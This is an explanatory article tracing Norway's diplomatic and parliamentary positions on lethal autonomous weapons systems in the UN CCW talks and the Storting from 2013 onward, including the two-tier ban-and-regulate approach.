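# Norway's position on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013–2025

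## The weapons, the UN talks and Norway's starting point

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets, including people, without further human action. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Norway entered the talks with legal doubts about the weapons and no view on whether a new treaty was needed, but by 2024 its government was calling for one. Campaigners had expected such a call much earlier, because Norway had helped to ban two other weapons in the preceding decades.

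### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States did not agree on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons until September 2026. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). The description covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without the human operator intervening. Earlier definitions are similar, and Norway brought its own to the talks in 2014. Four Oslo law students, Dyrud, Bårdsen and colleagues, compared several of them for the Norwegian Red Cross in *Autonome våpensystemer* (2022) and found three recurring elements: the system finds and selects a target, it attacks, and nobody intervenes in between. Whether the system steers itself does not matter, so a drone that flies itself home but fires only when a pilot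 presses the button is not an autonomous weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral body that promotes the law of war, says that whoever switches on an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will land. That person relies on a target profile, a pattern of sensor readings that sets off the attack. The Israeli Harpy is a "loitering munition", a flying warhead that can wait over an area and destroy itself in the attack. Weapons of this type usually home in on radar signals, and the Harpy's manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous.

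By this definition, autonomous weapons are not new. The ICRC's examples of systems already in use include air defences on warships and at military bases, defensive systems on tanks, and certain missiles. Some people also count the landmine as a primitive example. A warship's last-resort gun has only seconds to find and hit an incoming missile, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot, and hardly anyone in Geneva wants to ban it. A definition wide enough to cover the drones that campaigners fear will therefore also cover equipment that protects crews. Norway has a stake in this as a producer. Dyrud and colleagues give the Norwegian-made air-defence system NASAMS as an example of a type for which autonomous components could be especially relevant.

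One option is to classify weapons by human supervision. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop" who must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" who can stop one, and a human "out of the loop" who does neither. But Dyrud and colleagues point out that a law would regulate nothing if it defined weapons with an abort button as not autonomous and then required every autonomous weapon to have one.

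The chair of the Geneva talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, instead put on record in September 2026 that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. On that reading, a gun built to shoot down missiles fits the description if it can also kill people. He also said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, whereas a system counts as autonomous if they name only a class of targets and it selects among them. Sari thinks the capability test may be too broad, since a distant sensor might count as part of such a weapon merely because it could send it data. The ICRC (2026) called the description workable and urged states not to weaken it.

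In October 2025, Mei Ching Liu, a Singapore-based analyst, still listed the definition as one of the two main disputes, along with how to ensure human control (Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Some of the disagreement over the definition comes from honest confusion. In 2019 André Pettersen, a research director at Norway's defence research institute, said that autonomous weapons were not imminent, while the ICRC was soon counting examples in service. Both could be right, because they had different machines in mind. Some of the disagreement comes from self-interest, since a state that owns or builds such systems has reason to prefer a definition that excludes them. Dyrud and colleagues name the lack of agreed definitions as an important part of the reasoning behind Norway's restrained policy.

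### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon. The states at the UN talks in Geneva agree that it covers lethal autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough.

The most basic rule of international humanitarian law is distinction, which allows attackers to aim at fighters and military objects but never at civilians or civilian objects. How hard it is to apply this rule with a machine that works from a target profile depends on the target. A tank has a shape and heat signature that few civilian vehicles share. A fighter may look like a civilian, and a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target, even though the sensor readings may have barely changed.

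Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander has to weigh the two by judgment, and with an autonomous weapon must do so in advance, without knowing precisely where the strike will fall. The longer the weapon roams, the more the scene may have changed since anyone last assessed it. This is why the talks keep returning to limits on time and area. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version of the chair's working draft, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself.

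Accountability is a separate problem because the law binds states and people, not weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a wedding party for a convoy, it may be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, which generally requires a guilty mind. The commander may not have intended to hit civilians, and the programmer may never have imagined the situation. States agree that humans remain responsible, but this principle does not identify who is responsible in a given case. The draft therefore adds practical duties: a responsible chain of command, training, controls that operators can understand, and investigations when something goes wrong.

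Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that Norway has joined, requires states to review new weapons before using them. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can test a sample artillery shell and expect the next one to behave the same way. A system that learned to recognise targets from training data may behave differently in surroundings the data did not cover, and an update may change its behaviour again. The December draft would therefore have states repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how the system picks targets.

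Each state reviews its own weapons, however, and need not publish the result. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, told the September 2026 meeting that it would review weapons only according to its own obligations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) instead wanted a text that made the review requirements binding.

Campaigners have tried to address all these worries with one standard, "meaningful human control", which requires people to keep enough control over a weapon to answer for its use. The British group Article 36, named after the review duty, promoted the phrase but acknowledged that it was vague, writing in 2016 that "meaningful" mainly signals that the necessary form of control still needs defining. Control can be exercised when the weapon is designed, by its operator, or by the authorities that write the rules and investigate afterwards. A government can endorse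 the phrase while thinking of only one of these.

States at the Geneva talks disagree about what human control should require. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. Russia also called human control important but said each state should decide its form. Turkey rejected any reading that would require constant direct control. The chair's 2025 draft had settled for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves states to argue mostly over what is appropriate in each context.

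### The Geneva process and its veto

The CCW parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, ten of which dated from 2018. Those ten included the principles that humanitarian law applies in full, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and that states should assess the risks during design and testing. The eleventh was that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use is lawful. The principles are not binding, and accepting them, as Norway did, did not commit a state to any position on a treaty.

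The convention has 128 parties and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In 2021 the group met three times and could not agree on any substantive conclusions. The threat of a veto also affects the wording of agreements, because a majority that wants a result will give up wording to win the last objector's consent. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia got "negotiate" replaced by "elaborate" in the mandate for further talks in November 2026. Magnus Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his headline reflects that position, but news agencies also reported that states had softened the mandate.

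The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote, so a few states cannot block a resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, 164 states voted in favour and 5 against when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, considered a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. Such resolutions are not binding, though. Britain, Russia and other defenders of the CCW see it as the right forum, and it does have the advantage that the countries building the weapons take part. Norway had twice before faced the question of whether having such countries in the talks was worth giving them a veto.

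### A ban, two tiers or a declaration

Governments have proposed several remedies. A ban would outlaw a whole category of weapon in all circumstances. A political declaration is a public promise without legal force; the United States launched one in February 2023 on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. The two-tier approach prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulates all the others. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists it among the options as one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" (international humanitarian law). The approach concerns content, not legal form, so states could adopt it in a treaty or a declaration. Julien Thoni, the Swiss president of the November 2026 conference, similarly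 described the work ahead as sorting the weapons to forbid from those to regulate, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Under the chair's December 2025 draft, a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon. So is a small drone that crosses a battlefield looking for people who match a stored profile, such as a warm upright shape carrying something long. Both are autonomous even though an officer set the target parameters beforehand.

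The draft prohibits LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibits any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It does not prohibit the gun, which fires at fast objects heading straight for the ship within a few kilometres, because very little civilian traffic behaves like that. Under the draft's restrictions, the crew should still confine the gun to certain targets and a certain zone, be able to shut it down in time, and think carefully before switching it on near a busy harbour or a flight path.

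Whether the drone could be used lawfully depends on where it flies. In a town, its use would be unlawful because its target profile cannot distinguish a rifleman from a farmer with a spade or a soldier trying to surrender. If it flew for ten minutes over a trench line that civilians had left months earlier, a military lawyer could argue that this use was lawful, which would make the drone a regulated weapon. Under the draft, states "should" restrict LAWS to "military objects", a term that excludes soldiers, but they are not required to do so.

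In its August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the others to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships. Under this proposal the gun would still be legal, but the drone would be illegal even over the empty trench. A government that supports the two-tier approach therefore commits itself to rather little until it explains what belongs on the prohibited list, and Norway's statements have to be read with that in mind.

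### Why so much was expected of Norway

Oslo hosted the conference that adopted the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, after talks within the CCW had produced only restrictions. In 2006 the CCW parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, so Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited willing states to Oslo to start without the rest. They finished a treaty in 2008. Norway therefore knew from experience how to get round a veto. It also knew that major powers might stay out of the resulting treaty, since the United States, Russia and China had joined neither.

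The 2008 cluster treaty's definition of cluster munitions excludes certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided, among other conditions, that each submunition detects and engages a single target. A sensor that found its own target was therefore a reason to allow a weapon.

Norway also had reasons to be cautious. It is a founding member of NATO and depends for its defence on the United States, which has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. It also has a significant arms industry. The largest company, Kongsberg, is half-owned by the state and sells missiles and air defences to allied forces, so a broad ban could cover some of its products. Neither concern had stopped Norway from backing the treaty against cluster munitions. But those weapons were known to have harmed civilians in several wars, while in 2014 the case against autonomous weapons still rested largely on predictions.

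Three prime ministers had to consider this. Jens Stoltenberg of the Labour Party governed until October 2013, just before the CCW took up the subject. Erna Solberg, a Conservative, then governed until October 2021. Støre, who by then led Labour, succeeded her, and his coalition addressed autonomous weapons in its founding agreement, the Hurdal platform.

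## What Norway said in the UN talks

### Legal questions and no view on a treaty, 2014–2021

Norway stated its first position at the informal expert meeting of May 2014. Its general statement there, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), defined fully autonomous weapons as systems that search for, identify and attack targets, including human beings, with lethal force, "without a human operator intervening, and without meaningful human control".

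The final condition narrows the definition considerably. It excludes a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets if people keep meaningful control in some other way, for instance by fixing where and for how long it may operate. The delegation said Norway did not intend to address some highly automatic systems already in service, because they work within such tight limits of space and time that people do keep meaningful control. The exemption would presumably have covered a warship's last-resort gun against missiles. It suited Norway, which builds air defences, although the delegation gave only the legal reason. Norway may not have kept to the narrow definition. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch's survey of 97 countries' positions, quotes a Norwegian definition that lacks the final condition.

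Norway's main concern in 2014 was whether anyone could program a lethal autonomous weapon to stay within the law. It questioned whether the weapon could recognize that a soldier was trying to surrender, distinguish a combatant from a civilian, or weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without human help. Norway also warned that there might be nobody to hold responsible for a violation, which could erode recent progress on accountability in war.

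In these questions, the delegation assumed that the existing rules were adequate and asked whether machines could follow them. It did not mention a treaty, though Pakistan had called for a ban a year earlier. It complained that the meeting had few, if any, women among its expert speakers, and praised the line-up at the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' side events.

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. According to Human Rights Watch, Norway said that month that it still had not decided whether lethal autonomous weapons "warrant the development of a new international instrument". Norway took part in every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. It was not among the 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2020.

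Norway spoke twice in its own name at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, a speaker list from a disarmament monitoring project, also includes Norway among 16 states for which Switzerland delivered a closing statement. Norway was now speaking alongside Austria, Brazil and Chile, the sponsors of the 2018 proposal, but the group also included the Netherlands, whose government had dismissed a ban as "inexpedient and unfeasible". Membership of the group is therefore weak evidence that Norway had come to support a treaty.

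### Two tiers and a binding ban, 2023–2024

Norway had a clearer position by October 2023. In Norway's statement on conventional weapons to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, the diplomat Tor Henrik Andersen called the two-tier approach "a good basis for further progress". He said states had an opportunity to clarify and elaborate the rules before the technology fully matured, and that weapons with autonomous features must stay under meaningful human control. He also announced that Norway had co-sponsored Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly's first on the subject.

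Neither Andersen nor the resolution called for a treaty, and Andersen did not say what legal form the two tiers should take. The resolution stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, according to *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

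When Norway spoke in Geneva on 4 March 2024, the CCW's expert group (GGE) had a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed for a treaty or something weaker. William Sæter of the foreign ministry argued that because a treaty had not been ruled out, the elements should "be apt for inclusion in a binding instrument" (Norway, 2024). He wanted the group to finish its recommendations before the end of 2025, although its mandate ran until 2026. He did not quite call for a treaty, but he said Norway had "taken note" of the Secretary-General's appeal for one by 2026, and that to heed it the group should clarify the law's limits in a form suited to a binding instrument.

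Norway went further in its reply to the Secretary-General, dated 24 May 2024, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Norway "remains agnostic as to the specific form and legal status" of an instrument that clarifies how existing law applies, though it would welcome a protocol to the CCW. But it "supports a legally binding instrument to prohibit certain autonomous weapons systems", because a prohibition must be binding to be meaningful.

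The two are consistent if they refer to different tiers. Norway wanted the ban to be binding. It preferred a protocol for all other autonomous weapons but did not insist on one, and it could imagine separate instruments if that made negotiations easier. A binding ban with non-binding guidance on those other weapons would therefore have satisfied its 2024 call for a treaty. The call was not especially early. Of the 58 replies from states and intergovernmental bodies that Automated Decision Research summarised, 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument.

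### What Norway would ban and regulate

The content came largely from a working paper that Norway had submitted to the GGE that spring with Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. All seven are NATO members, but the alliance was divided, and Norway had sided with continental allies rather than the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) also lists rival draft articles from ten states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland.

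The seven governments divided autonomous weapons into two categories, and Norway repeated this division in its reply to the Secretary-General. One category consists of systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. These can set their own objectives, or change their programme or the framework of their mission without a human validating the change. A drone that found nothing to attack in its assigned zone and moved on to the next valley by itself would seem to belong in this category. Norway considers all such weapons already illegal and wants this stated explicitly in a future instrument.

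The other category covers systems that make their own decisions in critical functions, such as identifying and engaging a target, but do so within a framework that a military command has set. Norway would prohibit a weapon in this category if any of the following applies:

- It is inherently indiscriminate, or cannot tell military targets and enemy fighters from civilians, wounded or surrendering soldiers and other protected people or objects.
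- Its users cannot limit, anticipate and control its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.
- It is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
- They cannot operate it lawfully for some other reason.

Armed forces could use the remaining weapons under restrictions. Norway wanted states to agree to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Operators would need to understand the weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. People would always have to define the mission, monitor the system's reliability while it is deployed, approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters, and be able to exercise their own judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A system that learns from data may perform well and still be very hard to explain. If states took the duty to explain literally, it could exclude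 many weapons that are not on the list of prohibitions.

The ban itself looks less demanding. Few commanders would want a weapon that rewrites its own orders, so most armed forces would lose little by giving it up. The Dutch government had told earlier meetings that it considered such systems already illegal, but it still opposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons. If everything on Norway's list is already unlawful, that raises the question of what a treaty would add. Canada made this objection in its own reply, saying it was unclear which gaps a new instrument would fill.

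Norway thinks humanitarian law already forbids weapons without human control, but Australia said in its reply that it sees no express requirement for such control in the law. This disagreement suggests that an explicit rule would be useful to governments, even if Norway regards it as a clarification. Norway also accepted that "even new rules" might be needed if the old ones proved insufficient.

It was most reserved about weapons that target people. Twelve of the 58 replies mentioned the need to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used for that purpose. Austria wanted to ban those that select and attack people in ways that violate human dignity. Norway said only that the targeting of humans "raises important questions that States should address". Under its criteria, unlike under the Red Cross proposal, a drone that hunts for soldiers over a trench line that civilians have left could be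 lawful if its operators could confine it and it could recognise a surrender. (The second condition is hard to meet.)

Norway argued that applying humanitarian law properly is currently the most effective way for states to deal with the ethical concerns. Austria disagreed and wanted the instrument to cover human rights law and criminal law too, partly because police and border forces may one day use these weapons outside armed conflict. Norway had mentioned human rights law in its 2014 statement but did not in its 2024 reply.

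### From elements to negotiations, 2024–2025

In the First Committee's general debate in autumn 2024, Norway said that humans must retain accountability and control over autonomous weapons, and called for effective regulation to ensure this. Norway also sponsored that year's resolution, according to the UN library's record of the draft. In the resolution, the General Assembly reaffirmed its own role in the matter and pointed to its "near universal membership". Norway thus sponsored both the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while telling the Secretary-General that the CCW remained its "primary arena".

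Informal consultations followed in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Norway as speaking on 12 May, after a briefing by the chair of the Geneva talks, and on 13 May, in the session on security. It does not list Norway in the legal, humanitarian, technological or ethical sessions, though Austria spoke in all of them. A speaker list is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with a government that followed the New York meetings while doing its main work in Geneva.

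The next real change came in September 2025, when Norway was among the 39 CCW parties behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They called the chair's rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW. Norway had previously talked about what an instrument should contain, but was now prepared to start negotiating on a specific, imperfect draft and leave the outstanding disputes for the negotiations.

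Nina Selmer repeated the message to the First Committee on 23 October. In Norway's *Statement First Committee* (2025), she said that the CCW's 2026 review conference "should move us towards negotiations of an instrument containing these elements". In November Norway took a more visible role, submitting a *Working paper* (2025) with Brazil, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland. The paper restated the September position, now for 42 parties and two observer states, including France and Germany but not the United States, Britain or Russia.

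Two details of wording qualify this progress. The September and November texts refer to "an instrument" without the words "legally binding", and so does Selmer's passage on autonomous weapons. Leaving those words out probably helped to attract signatures, since Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that some supporters of negotiations on the chair's text had not yet explicitly backed a legal instrument. Norway had backed one in 2024, at least for the ban, and nothing it said in 2025 withdrew that support. Norway had also asked for "meaningful" human control in 2014, 2023 and 2024, but the joint texts welcome a growing convergence around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more for each state to decide.

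### The argument over the forum

Norway wants all this to happen inside the CCW. In its 2024 reply, it accepted that discussions elsewhere "can be fruitful", provided they help produce an instrument under the convention. It also joined the European Union's *Working paper* (2025), which describes the CCW and its protocols as an essential part of humanitarian law.

The main argument for the CCW is its membership. Human Rights Watch named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States as the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and all six belong to the convention and attend the talks. A treaty without them would mostly bind states that are not building the weapons. A state can prefer the CCW and still support a treaty, as Pakistan, Chile and the Philippines do in seeking a binding protocol there.

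The objection is that consensus lets any of those six stop the others. Human Rights Watch argued that consensus often produces agreement on the lowest common denominator. By September 2026, 70 CCW parties, a majority, had backed negotiations on the chair's text, but under the convention's rules a majority could not start them. Consensus also affects procedure. When the GGE opened its last session in August 2026, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental groups would not accuse states, and said it would otherwise reopen the matter. The CCW meeting that received Norway's working paper in November 2025 followed a shortened format. Delegations skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

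New Zealand complained in its reply to the Secretary-General that most CCW members are in the global North, whereas every state sits in the General Assembly.

Norway had helped create the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the CCW, but by 2025 that approach was in difficulty too. In her October statement asking for negotiations on autonomous weapons, Selmer also expressed concern that states were withdrawing from both treaties. This may partly explain why Norway did not propose another Oslo conference. Whether Norway is right to be patient with the CCW depends mostly on whether Russia and the United States would ever accept binding rules worth having. If they would not, each further mandate in Geneva takes time and achieves little. Norway's 2024 and 2025 texts set no date after which it would try elsewhere.

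### The 2026 talks and their outcome

In the last year of the GGE's mandate, Norway spoke at least five times in the formal meetings of March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research, though far less often than Russia and Austria.

Such counts cover only the public part of the work. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair opened the August session by listing informal consultations on two days in June for CCW parties and on three in August, with more planned for the evenings of the session. He held no general exchange of views, and he reminded delegations that the UN would post their statements only if they sent them in. Much of the bargaining over wording takes place in such consultations. A delegation could defend a binding ban in public but accept a softer text in private, or push harder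 in private than in public, and its published statements would look the same. Joint papers are similarly limited because they show what Norway was willing to sign, but not what it asked its partners to add or remove.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported on the first day that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing, according to The New Indian Express.

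The outcome is mixed when measured against Norway's requests. Selmer had asked the conference to move states "towards" negotiations, and an agreement to elaborate an instrument arguably does that. Norwegian diplomats had themselves used the word "elaborate" in 2023 and 2024. But Norway had also urged states to move quickly so that they could conclude negotiations by 2026, and that deadline has passed. A binding ban in a CCW protocol, which Norway described as desirable in 2024, is still possible, but it needs the consent of all the governments that would not accept the word "negotiate".

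## The parliamentary record and the 2021 government pledge

### Early agreement, 2017–2018

Several years before Norwegian diplomats had a view on a treaty, members of the Norwegian parliament, the Storting, agreed that autonomous weapons needed regulating. In 2017, when the Storting's foreign affairs and defence committee examined a government white paper on foreign and security policy, all its members agreed that Norway must develop its own expertise and "take necessary international initiatives" to regulate the development and use of fully and semi-autonomous weapons. They wanted the same for any other new technology that could challenge the basic principles of the law of war.

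Four years later, Lysbakken, Haltbrekken and colleagues quoted this passage in *Representantforslag 284 S (2020–2021)* as a mandate that the government had neglected. They gave its source as committee report 439 of the 2020–2021 session. But the agenda in Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2021), the official record of debates, shows that that report is about the limits of the continental shelf. The white paper belongs to the 2016–2017 session, so they probably meant report 439 of that session.

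A comment of this kind carries political weight, but it is not a decision. The whole Storting must vote to make a formal request to the government, and the committee did not propose such a request in 2017.

In 2018 Knut Arild Hareide, then leader of the Christian Democrats, sent a written question about autonomous weapons to the foreign minister, the Conservative Ine Eriksen Søreide. She replied that Norway was among the states that doubted whether anyone could develop fully autonomous weapons able to operate within international law. She wrote that Norway's starting point was that any type of weapon that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law "must be regarded as prohibited".

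This principle is less strict than it sounds, because any government that accepts humanitarian law accepts that it forbids unlawful weapons, and the principle does not identify any. Søreide's doubt matters more, because if fully autonomous weapons can never comply with the law, they are all illegal already. One could conclude that a treaty is unnecessary, or that states should write the prohibition down so that nobody can dispute it. Norway had not decided between these in 2018, and the disagreement in the Storting in 2021 was largely about the same choice.

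### The Socialist Left's motion of April 2021

On 8 April 2021 Audun Lysbakken, the leader of the Socialist Left party, and three party colleagues submitted a member's motion, which a committee examines before the vote. The four asked the government to ensure that Norway took a leading role in international work for a treaty that "prohibits lethal autonomous weapons systems and preserves human control". They also asked it to bring the Storting a proposal for regulating autonomous weapons technology, so that Norwegian companies did not contribute to systems that could be considered unacceptable.

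The case for a treaty was that existing law assumes decisions are made by people whom a court can hold to account. If sensors determine when and where a weapon uses force, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the deaths. Lysbakken and colleagues therefore thought the problem went beyond the weapons' technical shortcomings.

The proposers also thought the Geneva talks were too slow. In November 2019 the CCW parties had agreed only on two more years of work on a "normative and operational framework", and the pandemic had delayed that work. The United States and Russia were among the states holding up the talks. The proposers concluded that Western countries with advanced arms industries had to take the lead, and named Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Finland as possible partners. They recalled Norway's part in the treaties against chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and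 complained that it had become more passive in recent years.

The proposers were less clear about how much they wanted to ban. In their reasoning they wrote of a treaty against "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which could have allowed a warship's defensive gun. Their formal request covered lethal autonomous weapons without that qualification, so under a wide definition it would have covered the gun as well. For the companies, they ruled out any direct or indirect contribution to lethal autonomous weapons in their reasoning, but their request covered only "unacceptable" systems, a word they did not define.

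The request about companies was a response to the government's new defence industry strategy, which listed autonomous systems and artificial intelligence as one of eight areas of expertise for Norwegian arms makers. According to the proposers, the strategy hardly mentioned the technology's problems and did not discuss how Norwegian law would keep up with it.

### Søreide's reasons against it

Søreide answered the committee in a letter of 30 April. The committee's report refers to two of her points: the pandemic had delayed the CCW's expert group, and it was hard to regulate a field in which civilian and military technology were merging. She explained her reasons more fully in the chamber on 9 June.

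On the treaty, she said that humanitarian law would apply in full to autonomous weapons and prohibited any that could not comply with it. Norway was taking an active part in the expert group and had joined a Franco-German declaration endorsing the 11 guiding principles. She wanted working rules to secure meaningful human control, but said that the term "autonomous weapons" covered very different systems and had no internationally accepted definition. As far as anyone knew, no weapon was yet fully autonomous, though that could change soon. She added that some autonomy might even be desirable, because it could reduce the risk of hitting civilians and protect soldiers better.

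Most of these are reasons to draft a ban carefully, not reasons to oppose one. Norway called for a binding ban in 2024 despite the lack of an agreed definition. The argument from existing law is stronger. The Socialist Left responded that technology was developing much faster than the law.

Søreide said restrictions on the arms industry would be "very demanding" to regulate, and gave artificial intelligence and the processing of large data sets as examples of technology with both civilian and military uses. In her view, states had to regulate the use of new technology rather than contributions to it.

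Lysbakken, who sat on the committee, accepted that this was difficult but argued that the blurred line between civilian and military technology was the reason the authorities had to make sure the law was robust enough. Norway could build on a 1987 act that already controlled the export of strategic goods, services and technology. But while an exporter usually knows what it is shipping and to whom, a company that writes image-recognition software may never find out which weapon it ends up in, and neither side explained how a rule would deal with that.

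### Agreement on regulation, and a recommendation to reject

The committee reported on 19 May, in Stortinget's *Innst. 492 S (2020–2021)*. All 17 members doubted whether fully autonomous weapons could operate within international law, and they repeated the principle from Søreide's 2018 answer almost word for word. They also said Norway "must work nationally and internationally" to regulate the development and use of fully and semi-autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and other new weapons technology. The purpose was to protect the basic principles of the law of war, including human control, accountability and the duty to attack only lawful targets.

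This went further than the 2017 comment by calling for national work as well as international initiatives. It did not mention a treaty or a ban.

The parties disagreed about how well Norway had done so far. All members except the five from Labour noted that Norway had taken several initiatives and signalled an active role. The Conservatives, Liberals and Christian Democrats, then in government together, rejected the Socialist Left's claim that Norway had been passive and pointed to its support for setting up the expert group.

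Labour and the Centre Party, both in opposition, took a position in between. They wrote that Norway could and should play a more active role in arms control and disarmament, and "take necessary initiatives to regulate the development" of fully and partly autonomous weapons. But they did not think the Storting should rush through a decision. Their reasons included Article 26 of the constitution, which gives the King, in practice the government, the power to conclude treaties, and the division of labour between the Storting and the government in foreign policy.

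The complaint about haste had some basis, since the committee finished its work less than six weeks after the proposers submitted the motion. The constitutional objection was weaker. Parliament would have asked the government to work for a treaty but left it to negotiate and sign one, so the objection was more about customary roles than about a legal obstacle. It also did not explain the rejection of the second request, which concerned rules for companies in Norway.

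All the parties on the committee except the Socialist Left recommended that the Storting reject the motion.

The debate on 9 June took less than ten minutes, at the end of a long agenda and in a chamber that Søreide described as not very full. Three people spoke. Emilie Enger Mehl of the Centre Party, who presented the report, said her party trusted the government to continue its work but thought Norway should be more active. Petter Eide of the Socialist Left said his side would lose the vote but had largely won the argument. He said that Labour and the Centre Party agreed completely with the motion "in both intention and content" and held back only out of respect for the government's prerogative. That overstated their agreement, because the two parties had endorsed regulation but had said nothing in favour of a ban. Søreide took the same report as support for her policy and said she was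 glad of the broad majority for the government to "continue doing what the government does".

The minutes of the sitting end before the vote, since the Storting votes at fixed times and may print the result in a different issue. The Storting almost certainly adopted the recommendation, because the six parties behind it had won 156 of the 169 seats at the previous election.

### The pledge in the Hurdal platform

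Labour and the Centre Party won power that autumn and promised, in their Hurdal platform of October 2021, to take the initiatives needed to regulate the development of fully and partly autonomous weapons. The wording is almost identical to what their members had written in the committee report five months earlier. Of those members, Støre became prime minister, the committee's chair, Anniken Huitfeldt, became foreign minister, and Mehl became justice minister.

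The two parties already held this position when they recommended rejecting the Socialist Left's motion, so the pledge was not a concession that campaigners won during the coalition talks, and it cannot be read as a promise to do what the motion had asked. It also built on the 2017 comment, in which every party on the committee called for "necessary" initiatives.

The 2021 pledge commits the government to initiatives for regulation, but it does not mention a ban or a treaty and sets no deadline. The word "necessary" leaves the government to decide how much to do. A binding protocol would satisfy the pledge, but so might a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

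The pledge refers only to regulating development, whereas the whole committee had wanted to regulate both "development and use". The wording is surprisingly ambitious in one respect, because Søreide had called development hard to regulate. Development takes place in companies and laboratories, including Norwegian ones, and the pledge, read literally, would require rules that apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The two parties did not explain the narrower wording, which may have been only shorthand.

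### The pledge in practice

The first test of the pledge came in May 2022, seven months into the coalition's term, when Huitfeldt answered a written question about why Norway had not joined a joint statement on autonomous weapons by 23 states. A year earlier she had herself called for a more active Norway, yet a sizeable group of states was now acting without it. The missing signature is weak evidence of the government's policy, because a government may object to a single phrase or prefer to work with other partners.

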